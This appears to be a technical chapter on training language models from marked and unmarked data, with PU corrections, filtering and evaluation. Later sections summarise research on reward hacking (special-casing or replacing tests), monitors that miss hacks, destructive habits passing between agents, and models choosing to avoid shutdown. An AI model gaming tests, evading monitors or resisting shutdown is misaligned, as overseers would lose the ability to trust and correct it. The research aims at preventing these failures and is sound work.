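A developer can also fine-tune the policy on its own responses that pass a check, such as a unit test or a filter against cheating. If the developer samples many responses to the medicine question and keeps every good one, the policy ends up giving A 62.5% of the time and B 37.5%, the same ratio of A to B as before. With only a few samples, B may be missing by chance, and the policy then unlearns it. Over many rounds, this can make the policy's answers less varied.

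Zhu, Xia and colleagues measured this loss in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025). They trained two versions of a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on 7,500 problems, with eight attempts at each. One version learned only from correct attempts and the other only from incorrect ones. The table shows the share of test problems that each version solved at least once in the given number of attempts.

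| Trained on | 1 attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 63.2% | 96.9% |
| Correct attempts only | 74.1% | 91.2% |
| Incorrect attempts only | 75.7% | 96.9% |
| Both, with a standard method | 76.6% | 96.3% |
| Both, with correct attempts at a tenth of the weight | 76.6% | 96.7% |

Training on correct attempts improved the model's accuracy on the first try, but it could no longer solve some problems it had previously solved within 256 tries.

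In theory, the two one-sided versions have the same goal, because the probabilities of correct and incorrect responses add up to 1 and raising one total lowers the other equally. With unlimited samples, their average updates would be identical. The difference probably comes from having only eight attempts per problem. Raising the probability of one correct answer makes all the correct answers outside the sample less likely, as happened to B, while lowering the probability of an incorrect answer makes them more likely.

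Learning from failures alone does not work for every model. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison on three models. On a mathematics model similar to the one above, training on only successes or only failures helped, but less than training on both. On a model already trained to reason using a stronger model, either kind alone made performance worse. A general model learned to guess answers without working through the problem when trained only on successes, and began to produce garbled text when trained only on failures. In a separate test on the mathematics model, giving successes half the weight of failures worked best.

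Both studies had an automatic check to identify the failures. The company has no such check, so any unlabeled responses it adds as contrast will include good ones.

### Accepted responses, rejected responses or both

Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Negative Feedback, or Positive Feedback or Both*, wrote a single objective that covers all three cases. Their method, PMPO, maximizes

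α · (average log-probability of accepted responses)
− (1 − α) · (average log-probability of rejected responses)
− β · (distance from the reference model)

The reference model is usually the policy before this training. With α = 1 and β = 0, the method is ordinary fine-tuning on accepted responses. With α = 0, it learns only from rejected responses and needs the last term. Without that term, training could keep lowering the log-probability of rejected responses forever, because log-probability has no lower limit, and the freed probability could go to any other response, including gibberish.

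The distance is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, and in this form, penalizing it has the same effect as training the model to imitate random outputs of the reference model. Suppose 60% of those outputs are good and β is 2.5. Imitating them raises the probability of bad responses with a total weight of 2.5 × 0.4 = 1, which exactly cancels the push against rejected responses. Only a push toward good responses remains, although the developer labeled only bad ones. A smaller β would let training lower the probability of bad responses without limit, and a larger one would leave some of that probability in place.

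The clearest figures come from Abdolmaleki and colleagues' experiment with a robot that stacks objects. They had 140,000 recorded episodes and labeled the individual steps in the first 40,000 as accepted or rejected. Imitating all episodes gave an average reward of 24, and imitating only the accepted steps gave 27. Imitating all episodes while training the model to avoid rejected steps gave 77, and adding the accepted steps as positive examples raised this to 93. The researchers say they built the dataset to make the effect strong, since the labeled episodes contained few good examples.

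They also trained Gemma 2B, a small language model, on 500,000 prompts. A reward model ranked four responses to each prompt, and the top two counted as accepted. All three versions learned, and the one that used both kinds of response learned fastest. It was also the quickest to exploit errors in the reward model, which made its answers worse by an independent measure.

### When half of the contrast set is good

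The contrast set is the set of responses whose probability training lowers. If half of them are good, half of the downward pressure is applied to good responses. The amount of harm depends on the weights in the training objective.

Suppose the company trains the model to make marked conversations more likely and unmarked ones less likely, counting each conversation once. Training then raises the likelihood of good responses 1,500 times and lowers it 4,500 times, so good behavior becomes less likely overall. If the two sets instead have equal total weight, and half of the unmarked set is good, good responses get a net weight of +0.5 (1 − 0.5) and bad ones get −0.5. Training then moves the model in the right direction, but half as strongly as if every unmarked response were bad.

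A PU correction uses the marked responses to cancel the part of the push that falls on hidden positives, by the same subtraction as in the unbiased risk. If h is the share of good responses in the contrast set, the corrected downward push is

(push on the contrast set − h · the same push on marked responses) / (1 − h)

With h = 0.5, the push down on good responses disappears, which leaves +1 for good responses and −1 for bad ones.

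At the start of training, the correction only doubles every push, much as a higher learning rate would. It matters more later, because the usual logistic loss pushes less on a response that already has a good score. If a kind of response is always good, the correction lets its score keep rising instead of stopping when it implies a two-thirds chance of being good, which is where the upward and downward pushes would otherwise balance.

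The cancellation holds only on average, because training makes some good texts less likely and different ones more likely. A model that memorizes individual texts will still make the unmarked ones less likely. The correction also assumes that the marked responses resemble the good responses left unmarked. Suppose the company's 6,000 good responses are half direct answers and half correct refusals, and users mark 40% of the answers but only 10% of the refusals. The table shows the total push on each group at the start of training, with equal weight on the marked and unmarked sets and without the indirect effects of the softmax.

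| Responses | Imitation | Contrast | Contrast with PU correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good direct answers | +0.80 | +0.59 | +1.25 |
| Correct refusals | +0.20 | −0.12 | −0.25 |
| Bad responses | 0 | −0.47 | −1.00 |

Imitation increases correct refusals too little, while contrast reduces them. The correction doubles that mistaken reduction along with everything else. Weighting each mark based on its propensity would fix the problem if the company knew the propensities.

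Even a truly bad response shares much of its text with good ones. Similarly, Slinko and colleagues found that most steps in the failed agent runs they examined were not mistakes. *ResRL* (2026) reduces the penalty on parts of a wrong answer whose internal representations resemble those of correct answers. On mathematics problems, it achieved 9.4% higher average accuracy than training on failures alone.

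### The model's own outputs as contrast

The cheapest contrast set is the policy's own output. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, start from a model already fine-tuned on demonstrations. For each prompt, their method, SPIN, samples a response from the current model and trains a new version to prefer the demonstration:

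score(y) = λ · log(p_new(y) / p_old(y))

loss = log(1 + exp(score(own output) − score(demonstration)))

The new version then generates the next round's outputs. SPIN uses the loss from direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward model. DPO relies on someone's judgment of which response is better, whereas SPIN assumes that the demonstration always is.

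Using 50,000 demonstrations, SPIN raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average on standard benchmarks from 58.1 to 63.2, and its score on a conversation test from 5.9 to 6.8 out of 10. More fine-tuning on the same kind of demonstrations didn't raise the scores further and sometimes lowered them, so contrast can get more out of demonstrations than imitation does. The SPIN model did about as well as one trained on 62,000 additional preference pairs.

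SPIN reaches its optimum when the policy matches the demonstrations, but a policy can give good responses without matching them. Suppose the policy already answers a set of prompts correctly 95% of the time, but less formally than the experts. Then 95% of the responses that SPIN trains it to make less likely on those prompts are correct, and the policy may learn little besides formality. A PU correction would not help much, because it would protect only good answers that resemble the demonstrations.

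Training also becomes unstable as the model's outputs approach the demonstrations. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Triplets Better Than Pairs* that once the output and the demonstration are identical, the loss is the same for every policy and no longer guides training. They also show that a higher score need not mean a higher probability. If a demonstration's probability rises from 1% to 2% and that of the model's own output falls from 10% to 8%, the demonstration has the higher score, but the model is still four times as likely to produce its own output as the demonstration.

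T-SPIN removes the old model from the score and adds a second comparison, in which the current model's output should score higher than the original model's. This comparison still provides a training signal after the first one weakens, but it assumes that training has been improving the responses. With a quarter of the demonstrations, T-SPIN matched or beat fine-tuning on the full set. *SPACE* (2025) addresses the instability with separate loss terms for demonstrations and outputs.

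*Positive-Unlabeled Reinforcement Learning Distillation for On-Premise Small Models* avoids calling the model's own outputs bad. The small model scores several of its own answers by comparing them with one answer from a larger model, the anchor. Training then uses the scores as follows:

1. Subtract the score that the small model gives the anchor itself.
2. Turn the differences into target shares that add up to 1, with larger shares for better answers.
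3. Train the small model to divide its probability among the sampled answers in those proportions, while staying close to its starting point.

Training compares the small model's answers only with one another. If all of them are good, it moves probability from one good answer to another, and never from them to the anchor. The method has no class prior and no correction for hidden positives, so it is positive-unlabeled only in a loose sense.

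The table shows how often a third model preferred a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's answers to GPT-4o's. All four versions started with fine-tuning on the larger model's answers.

| Second stage of training | Writing, task 1 | Writing, task 2 | Counting and probability | Geometry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.8% | 56.8% | 53.3% | 61.3% |
| More imitation | 35.2% | 46.2% | 55.8% | 67.8% |
| Own answer treated as worse (DPO) | 49.2% | 53.3% | 46.2% | 45.7% |
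| Anchor method | 58.8% | 68.3% | 57.8% | 72.4% |

Treating the small model's answer as the worse one hurt performance on all four tasks, most of all in geometry, perhaps because many of its answers there were correct. The paper concludes that more imitation is worse than stopping after the first stage and that every preference method brings clear gains. Its mathematics results contradict both claims, since more imitation helped there and the simple DPO method did not.

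### Other people's texts and missing findings

The method that Ma and colleagues use to make a model write like a particular user, called C-BPO, minimizes this version of the non-negative PU risk:

G + (1/(1 − α)) · max(0, U − αB)

G and B are the losses on the user's own texts when the target label is "good" and "bad", respectively. U is the loss on other people's texts when the target label is "bad", and α replaces the class prior.

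Ma and colleagues tested the correction by varying the contrast set. The uncorrected methods did markedly worse when the contrast texts came from the users most similar to the target user than when they came from randomly chosen users, as one would expect if more of the similar users' texts were good. C-BPO performed well in both cases. When the target user had written little, using 1.5 times as many contrast texts as user texts gave worse results than using equal numbers.

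A rival method in the same tests used the model's own poor samples as the contrast and had no PU correction. Its outputs overlapped more in wording with the user's real texts than those of ordinary fine-tuning on all five tasks, though less than C-BPO's. Choosing the contrast set more carefully can therefore provide some of the correction's benefit.

In medical reports, the unlabeled examples are things a doctor did not mention. Radiologists often leave a minor finding out of a chest X-ray report because the patient's doctor asked about something else, and a model trained on such reports learns to leave out minor findings too. *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* had two radiologists review X-rays and compared their judgments with the original reports.

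| Finding | Present but not in the report | Reports without the finding where it was present |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid around the lung | 11.3% | 19.8% |
| Partly collapsed lung | 38.2% | 9.9% |
| Enlarged heart | 43.8% | 7.2% |

The middle column is 1 minus the label frequency, and the last column is the share of hidden positives among the unlabeled reports. The two can differ greatly. For example, doctors failed to mention almost half of the enlarged hearts, but when a report did not mention one, the heart was usually normal. A finding counted as present if either radiologist thought it probable, so the figures may be somewhat high.

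The method, PU-DPO, has a language model edit each draft report into two versions, one that mentions a particular finding and one that omits it. Ordinary DPO would prefer the version without the finding whenever the original report omits it. PU-DPO estimates how common the finding really is and subtracts the expected share of mistaken preferences, again using the unbiased risk.

To test this, the team deleted the finding at random from 10% to 30% of the reports that mentioned it and gave PU-DPO the true class prior. Ordinary DPO detected fewer real findings as the deletion rate rose. PU-DPO still detected about 76% of them when 30% were deleted, with a similar rate of false alarms. A version of DPO designed for noisy preferences did not solve the problem, because it relies on mislabeled pairs standing out from the rest.

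On real reports, PU-DPO recovered more omitted findings than DPO overall, but the test set of 500 images was too small for firm conclusions. PU-DPO brought no improvement for enlarged hearts, the one condition where a statistical test rejected SCAR. Underestimating the class prior was safer than overestimating it, because an underestimate makes the method behave more like ordinary DPO, while an overestimate led the model to report findings that were not there. Kiryo and colleagues found that overestimating was safer for image classifiers, so a developer should consider which mistake would do more harm.

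### Sorting unlabeled responses with a threshold

The last method labels the unlabeled responses as good or bad before training on them. *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025) introduces this method, SSPO, which starts with a small set of pairs in which people have picked the better response. SSPO scores each response by its average log-probability per token under the policy. It then finds the threshold that best separates the winning responses from the losing ones, and treats unlabeled responses above the threshold as winners and the rest as losers. Training relies on the labeled pairs at first and gradually shifts toward the unlabeled responses, and SSPO recalculates the threshold as training proceeds.

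In the main test, SSPO used 20,786 unlabeled responses and either 611 or 6,113 labeled pairs. The table shows how often a judge preferred the trained model's answers to a standard set, after adjusting for length.

| Model and number of pairs | SSPO | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, 611 pairs | 26.7% | 18.2% |
| Mistral 7B, 6,113 pairs | 30.0% | 19.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, 611 pairs | 14.8% | 14.9% |
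| Llama 3 8B, 6,113 pairs | 20.7% | 16.7% |

The gains on Mistral are large, but some of the competing methods used only the labeled pairs. Part of the advantage may therefore come from more training on well-written text, regardless of the threshold's effect.

SSPO also takes a class prior, which it uses to weight the presumed winners and losers. On Mistral with 6,113 pairs, a prior of 0.5 worked best, and priors of 0.1 and 0.9 both scored about 4 points lower. The unlabeled responses came from a dataset that developers normally use as demonstrations, so probably far more than half were good. The best prior is therefore a better guide to how to balance the two groups than to the true share of good responses.

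SSPO could mislabel unusual good answers. Its score measures how likely the policy is to write a response, so a correct refusal that the policy would rarely produce could fall below the threshold. SSPO also needs some losing responses to set the threshold. The company's button does not provide any, so reviewers would have to find them first.

### Choosing between imitation and contrast

The choice depends on h, the share of good responses in the contrast set, and on how well the company knows it. If the company uses an estimate ĥ, the corrected pushes at the start of training are too strong or too weak by a factor of

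(1 − h) / (1 − ĥ)

Overestimating h, the share of good responses in the contrast set, by 5 points makes the contrast 11% too strong when h is 50% and twice as strong as it should be when h is 90%. The error should therefore be small compared with 1 − h, the share of bad responses.

| Good responses in the contrast set | What the company knows | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Less than about 15% | A rough estimate | Contrast, even without a correction |
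| About 15% to 80% | h to within a quarter of the bad share, and the marks are representative | Contrast with a PU correction |
| About 15% to 80% | No good estimate, or the marks are uneven | Imitation |
| More than about 80% | Anything | Imitation |

The cutoffs are matters of judgment, and a company that would lose a lot by suppressing a rare kind of good response should set the first cutoff lower. Imitation is the default in doubtful cases because its errors are milder. A model trained this way underuses good responses that users seldom mark, but it isn't trained to avoid them.

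In the company's log, 53% of the unmarked conversations are good. If reviewers judged 200 of them, their estimate of that share would have a margin of error of about 7 points, well under a quarter of the 47% that are bad. The company could then use the unmarked responses as contrast, with a correction, if users mark all kinds of good response at similar rates. If users rarely mark correct refusals, the company should imitate the marked responses or estimate the propensities first. The reviewers would also find about 94 bad responses, and the company could train the model to make these less likely without any correction, as long as it kept the policy close to its starting point.

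If the contrast set consists of the policy's own outputs, h rises as training succeeds, just as π does for a reward model. Imitation is the better choice once 90% of the outputs are good, so the company should judge a new sample of outputs before each round of training.

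## Deciding what to do with filtered-out conversations

Before the company trains on its log, it might use a classifier to remove conversations that look bad. It then has to decide whether the removed conversations are useful, which depends on the kinds of mistakes the classifier makes.

Suppose the filter removes 90% of bad conversations, 5% of good everyday ones and 30% of good sensitive ones. A filter that relies on words about drugs or lawsuits could easily make errors this uneven, because those words appear in both helpful and harmful answers.

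| | Good | Bad | Total | Share good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday, kept | 2,850 | 200 | 3,050 | 93% |
| Sensitive, kept | 2,100 | 200 | 2,300 | 91% |
| Everyday, removed | 150 | 1,800 | 1,950 | 8% |
| Sensitive, removed | 900 | 1,800 | 2,700 | 33% |

Of the 4,650 removed conversations, 1,050 (22.6%) are good, and 900 of those good conversations are sensitive. The 5,350 kept conversations still include 400 bad ones (7.5%).

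### Six options

| Option | What it assumes about the filter |
|---|---|
| Drop the conversation | The filter removes all kinds of good conversation at similar rates and misses few bad ones |
| Train on the context but not the response | The filter can tell which response is at fault |
| Keep the conversation with a tag | A flag means much the same thing on every topic |
| Rewrite the response | Flagged responses need changing, and the rewriter knows how |
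| Use the response as a negative | Nearly everything the filter removes is bad |
| Send the conversation for review | Very little, if reviewers can read enough of the pile |

Training on the context works because a developer can leave any part of a text out of the loss. The model still reads that part but does not learn to produce it. If one response out of six is bad, the developer can leave it out of the loss and train on the other five, including any that correct the mistake. Slinko and colleagues handled harmful steps in agent runs this way. The option is less useful when a conversation has only one response, since only the user's message is left.

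Rewriting keeps the user's question in the training data, which matters when the filter removes more than half of the sensitive conversations. But a third of the removed sensitive responses were already good. A cautious rewriter could turn a correct statement about a dose into advice to see a doctor, which would train the company's assistant to be less useful.

### Dropping the pile or training against it

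The table compares two of these options by total push, measured as it was for contrast training. The kept conversations have a total weight of +1, and the removed ones have a total weight of −1 if the company trains against them.

| Conversations | Drop the pile | Train against it |
|---|---|---|
| Good everyday | +0.53 | +0.50 |
| Good sensitive | +0.39 | +0.20 |
| Bad | +0.07 | −0.70 |

If the company drops the filtered-out conversations, training slightly encourages bad responses, because the model still imitates the 400 that the filter missed. Training against the filtered-out conversations strongly discourages bad responses, but it also halves the push toward good sensitive ones. The PU correction would not restore the balance, because at first it only multiplies every push by the same factor, about 1.3 here.

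Training against the pile can also suppress one kind of good response even when the average push toward good sensitive responses is positive. Say 1,000 of the 3,000 good sensitive responses state an exact dose, and the filter removes 800 of those but only 100 of the others. The push toward correct statements about doses is then +0.04 if the company drops the pile and −0.13 if it trains against it. In the second case, the assistant would learn to avoid giving doses.

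Only 8% of the removed everyday conversations are good, which is below the rough limit of 15% for using a contrast set without a correction, so the company could train against them. It could keep the removed sensitive conversations out of training until someone has read a sample.

### The same problem in lending

Banks have long faced a version of this problem. A bank learns whether an applicant repays a loan only if it grants one, so its repayment records cover only accepted applicants. It still has to use those records to score everyone who applies. Credit analysts call the attempt to fill in the missing outcomes "reject inference".

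One approach counts every rejected loan applicant as someone who would have defaulted. If the company likewise labeled every removed conversation as bad and every kept one as good when training its next filter, the new filter would learn that 54% of sensitive conversations are bad. The true figure is 40%, so the old filter's bias would carry over.

Another approach assumes that rejected applicants would have repaid as often as similar accepted ones. This relies on the "selected at random" assumption (SAR), so it fails if a loan officer also relied on an unrecorded impression. It also fails if the lender compares applicants on too little information. If the company matched conversations by topic alone, it would see that 91% of the kept sensitive conversations are good and estimate that about 2,460 of the 2,700 removed ones are good too, when the true number is 900.

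A bank can get a reliable answer by lending to a few randomly chosen applicants it would normally reject and accepting some losses. It is cheaper for the company to review a few randomly chosen removed conversations, because a reviewer can judge a conversation without anyone acting on it.

### When every kept answer is clean

Removing bad answers can fail even if the filter makes no mistakes. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025) describes an experiment in which GPT-4o-mini solved programming problems that came with tests, one of which was wrong. To pass the wrong test, the model had to "hack", which here means writing code that treats the test's input as a special case. The researchers did the following:

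1. They instructed the model to pass the tests even if this required special cases, and it hacked 28% of the time.
2. They sampled ten answers to each problem and kept only honest ones. A language model judged the answers, and the researchers also checked them by hand. This left 146 examples.
3. They deleted the instruction from these examples and fine-tuned the model on them.

On new problems of the same kind, the fine-tuned model hacked significantly more often than the original. When the researchers left the instruction in the training examples, hacking fell.

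This probably happened because the examples included the model's reasoning as well as its code. Half of the reasoning texts mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noted that a test was wrong. Without the instruction, the examples taught the model to think about passing tests when nobody had asked it to.

The researchers also fine-tuned other models on GPT-4o-mini's answers. Hacking rose in GPT-4o and fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, which had hacked often before the fine-tuning. In every model, deleting the instruction led to more hacking than leaving it in.

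Some readers of the post objected that filtering favors problems that are hard to hack, where a model can do little more toward hacking than talk about the tests. Sampling ten answers per problem weakens this objection, because it often produced an honest answer even to problems that invited hacking. Readers also objected, correctly, that filtering makes training differ from testing, since the model trains on no hacks but is free to hack when tested. However, any company that filters its data creates the same difference.

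A third objection is to the researchers' statement that training on honest answers without the instruction produced nearly as much hacking as ordinary training on hacks. This comparison makes the honest answers look worse than they were, because the ordinary training kept the instruction, so the model could learn to hack only when told to.

The researchers agreed that training a model on the code alone, without the reasoning, would be informative, but they did not do it. If hacking no longer rose, a filter that also read the reasoning could probably prevent the problem. If hacking still rose, the cause would have to be something in the honest code itself. The evidence is also limited to a single programming task and a multiple-choice version of it, and the researchers say this effect is almost certainly not why today's leading models hack.

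It is therefore worth recording the prompt that produced each response. If the company's assistant had been instructed to keep users talking, deleting that instruction from the training data could teach the next model to do so unprompted. Making the prompt more permissive before training can help. In *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* (2026), the same researchers generated responses under prompts that discouraged misbehavior, then trained on them as if the prompts had permitted it. The resulting models resisted misbehavior better, even when instructions allowed it.

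### Traits that pass through a filter

In 2025, a team led by Alex Cloud reported that a model can pick up a trait from text with no visible connection to that trait, which they called "subliminal learning". Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the main experiment in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. They told a "teacher" model that it loved a certain animal and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any output that was not a properly formatted list, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model, the "student", on 10,000 of the rest. For several animals, the student became more likely to name that animal as its favorite.

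The effect can be large. When the teacher's prompt was about Donald Trump, a Qwen student named Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for a student trained on numbers from an ordinary teacher. A simple classifier barely distinguished a panda-loving teacher's numbers from ordinary ones (AUROC 0.53), so a filter applied to one example at a time would have had little signal to use. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found the effect in eight further tasks, even after GPT-4.1 had screened the data for references to the trait.

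But the effect is fragile. In van der Weijden and colleagues' experiments, a Ministral model showed almost no effect, and some Qwen students became less likely to name the teacher's animal. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer in either direction between Qwen and OLMo, which are from different model families.

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trace the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the model's original weights unchanged. The effect was strongest for add-ons of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on using the same system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) in training and testing. In one case, a student named wolves in 50% of its answers with the prompt from training and in 13% with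 no prompt, compared with 9% before training.

A preference for wolves is harmless, but Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, tested whether a dangerous habit would pass from teacher to student. They trained a teacher to delete files and accounts, then had it write 400 plans for tasks that didn't call for deletion. They discarded every plan that contained a word like "delete" or "wipe" or that named a destructive tool, and trained students on the rest. They then gave the students ambiguous tasks, such as handling a suspicious file. The table shows the results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

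| Student's training data | Chose a destructive action first, in a written plan | Destroyed something, when actions took effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2% | 6.4% |
| Plans from a teacher trained on random tasks | 16.4% | 5.4% |
| Plans from a teacher trained to use reversible actions | 6.9% | 11.2% |
| Plans from the teacher trained to delete | 35.5% | 33.9% |

The two control students show that training on short plans makes a model quicker to act, whatever the teacher's habits, which explains part of the first column. In the second column, where students could investigate before acting, the gap between the last two rows is still about 23 points. The size of the effect is uncertain, because three repetitions of the main experiment gave 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8%. A second filter, with a language model as judge, removed one more plan out of 1,200 and did not reduce the transfer.

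The keyword filter may itself have conveyed some of the signal. It kept 64, 245 and 127 of the 400 plans in each repetition, and the student trained on only 64 plans was the most destructive. Some tasks disappeared from the data, and a student might learn something from which tasks remain. But a teacher with a stronger habit would also lose more plans to the filter, which could explain the pattern equally well. In larger models, the filter kept most of the data and the habit still transferred.

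Dang and colleagues also report some transfer from Llama to Qwen, where destructive choices rose from 16.2% to 25.5%. But they also rose by 15 points in Llama students trained on plans from a teacher without the destructive habit, so the Qwen result is weak evidence that such habits cross between model families. All their students used LoRA, so the experiment did not test whether training all the weights would remove the effect.

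Rewriting offers only partial protection. According to *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026), students still picked up the teacher's trait from paraphrased data in many of the cases tested.

These results matter most when a company fine-tunes a model on the output of a closely related model. If one version of the company's assistant turns out to have a dangerous habit, discarding all of that version's output is safer than filtering it. A high removal rate is also a reason to investigate the source. The company's filter removes 46.5% of the log, which might mean that the assistant that produced it is a poor one to imitate.

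### Penalizing flagged answers or leaving them out

In reinforcement learning, the policy keeps producing new responses, and the developer has to decide what to do with the ones a monitor flags. *Steering RL Training* compares two options. A penalty lowers the flagged response's reward, so training makes similar responses less likely. Screening leaves the response out of the update, which is the equivalent of dropping a conversation.

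The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a loophole that let the model replace the function that tested its code. Without intervention, the model learned to use the loophole within about 100 training steps and eventually used it in 79% of its answers. The researchers then tried both choices with several monitors, running each combination three times. The penalty was as large as the reward for a correct answer, so a detected hack earned no more than a failure.

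With a perfect monitor, the final rate of hacking was about 0% with penalties and 0.9% with screening. Some hacking remained under screening even though the model was never rewarded for a successful hack. The model was rewarded for correct answers that also contained an attempt to replace the test function, because the monitor did not count these as hacks. Such attempts became more common under screening and led to some real hacks, whereas penalties discouraged hacks directly.

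The difference was larger with imperfect monitors. A linear probe on the model's activations was right about 80% of the time during training. The model never learned to hack when the probe was used for penalties, but it did in one of three runs when the probe was used for screening. Claude Haiku 4.5 was right only about half the time, although it caught 85% to 95% of the hacks. Using it for penalties still gave some protection, but the model learned to hack in two of three screening runs. In one run with the probe, screening eventually removed more than half of the responses, which gave the hacks the probe missed more influence over each update.

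Penalties did more damage to the model's programming ability when the monitor was inaccurate, because they also fell on honest answers. The researchers simulated a less accurate monitor by randomly reversing some of a perfect monitor's labels, so the mistakes fell on all kinds of honest answers. The company's filter makes most of its mistakes on good sensitive responses, so a policy could reduce its penalties by refusing sensitive requests. Penalties would therefore probably do more damage for the company than this experiment implies. They suit a monitor that catches nearly all bad responses and spreads its false alarms evenly. When the false alarms concentrate on one topic, screening is safer for that topic.

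### Making toxic examples on purpose

Xu, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *Refining Positive and Toxic Samples for Dual Safety Self-Alignment of LLMs*, argue that developers waste useful information when they discard toxic text. Their method, PT-ALIGN, has a model write about 16,000 harmful requests, each with a harmless answer and a deliberately toxic one. People write or check fewer than 50 examples. Training then raises the probability of the harmless answers and adds this loss for each token of a toxic answer:

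−0.4 · log(1 − p)

Here p is the probability the model assigns to the token. The push on a token's score is proportional to p, so it shrinks as the token becomes unlikely. This keeps the model from lowering the probability of bad responses without limit. The method also does not penalize opening words that the two answers share.

The table shows results for Llama 2 13B. A lower harm score is better. The other columns give the share of questions on which the model preferred the better of two answers.

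| Training | Harm score | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.21 | 74.1% | 81.4% |
| Harmless answers only | 0.43 | 98.3% | 76.3% |
| Harmless and toxic answers | 0.30 | 98.3% | 81.4% |

Most of the safety gain came from the harmless answers. The toxic ones seem to have kept the model from becoming less helpful, but the helpfulness test has only 59 questions, so the difference amounts to three answers.

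Although the paper begins with discarded text, its toxic examples come from the model rather than a filter. The model wrote them to be toxic, so nearly all of them should be real negatives. The conversations the company removed would be a much worse source because 22.6% of them are good. If the company wants negatives, it could have a model write bad answers to sensitive questions, then check a sample, though these answers would cover only the faults that someone thought to ask for.

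### Tags in place of removal

In 2023, a team led by Tomasz Korbak tested a way to keep undesirable text in pretraining data. The team scored each passage with a reward model and put a marker before the passage to show whether its score was high or low. When the trained models wrote text after the high-score marker, they produced up to ten times less undesirable content than models with ordinary pretraining. The team compared five methods, including filtering, and adding markers gave the best balance between behavior and ability.

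Tagging does not correct the filter's mistakes. Suppose the company tags each conversation "kept" or "removed" and always uses the "kept" tag when the assistant is deployed. A model that learned the tags perfectly would respond as if it had trained only on the kept conversations. About 7.5% of its responses would still be bad, and the kinds of good response that the filter tends to remove would still be too rare. Tagging does let the model learn facts and language from the removed conversations. But the model also learns how to produce bad responses, and someone might find a way to use the "removed" tag.

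A tag can also be an instruction, as in "inoculation prompting", where the developer trains the model with a prompt that asks for the bad behavior and removes the prompt afterwards. The aim is for the model to associate the behavior with the request. *Steering RL Training* tested this on the loophole and found modest protection that varied greatly between runs. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) instead labels training data by how it was evaluated, aiming to make the model behave as it would under stricter evaluation. Its two experiments are small by design and provide only early evidence.

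### Adding good text

The company could also leave out the removed conversations and add more good examples. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) compared removing text with adding it. They pretrained four models with 6.9 billion parameters that differed only in their training text about AI. For one model, they used a keyword list to remove most text about AI, which affected about 9% of documents. For two others, they kept everything and added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved either well or badly.

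The researchers then gave each model two sets of scenarios. Each scenario had two possible actions, and the researchers counted how often the model chose the misaligned one, such as avoiding a shutdown. They had written the synthetic documents to match the first set of scenarios but not the second.

| Pretraining text | Matching scenarios | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
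| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing text, even when all the original text was kept. Some of the advantage persisted after further training as an assistant. After this training, when prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on text about well-behaved AI. Scores on standard tests of ability fell by at most four percentage points.

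The comparison is somewhat unfair to filtering, because the keyword list removed both favorable and unfavorable text about AI. The added documents were also unusually well targeted, with about 2,800 for each matching scenario. The result for the other scenarios shows that the models learned more than the answers to particular questions. However, choosing between two written options is easier than behaving well over a long task.

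### Where reviewers' time goes furthest

The company can recover good sensitive conversations by having people read the removed ones. At five minutes each, the 2,700 removed sensitive conversations would take 225 hours and yield 900 good ones, or one for every 15 minutes of work. The 1,950 removed everyday conversations would take about 160 hours and yield 150, or one for every 65 minutes. Reviewers should therefore start with the sensitive conversations. Having an expert write a new response may take longer than 15 minutes, but could be the better choice for everyday conversations.

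If 225 hours is too much, the company can judge a random sample of 100 removed sensitive conversations in about eight hours. About 33 should be good, with a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. Because the sample is one in 27 of the removed sensitive conversations, each good one can go back into the training data with a weight of 27. Together the 33 would represent about 890 good conversations, close to the true 900, although they cannot cover every kind of good response that the filter removes. The company can train against the other 67, which are confirmed negatives.

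## Measuring the result without labeled bad examples

The company also has to find out how well its classifier, reward model or assistant works. The usual measures compare predictions with correct labels for both good and bad examples, but the company has only marked and unmarked conversations. These are enough for some of the measures if users mark all kinds of good conversation at similar rates.

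### What the marks can measure

The classifier in the earlier example accepts 62% of the log and 90% of the held-out marked conversations. Recall is the share of good conversations that it accepts. If the marks are a fair sample of good conversations (SCAR), recall is also 90%. Precision is the share of accepted conversations that are good, and calculating it requires the class prior π:

precision = π · recall / share accepted = 0.6 × 0.9 / 0.62 ≈ 0.87

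A company that doesn't know π can still compare classifiers. Precision times recall equals π · recall² / share accepted, and π is the same for every classifier, so the company can leave it out and use recall² / share accepted as the score. This classifier scores 0.81/0.62, or 1.31. A classifier that accepts everything scores 1, and a perfect one scores 1.67.

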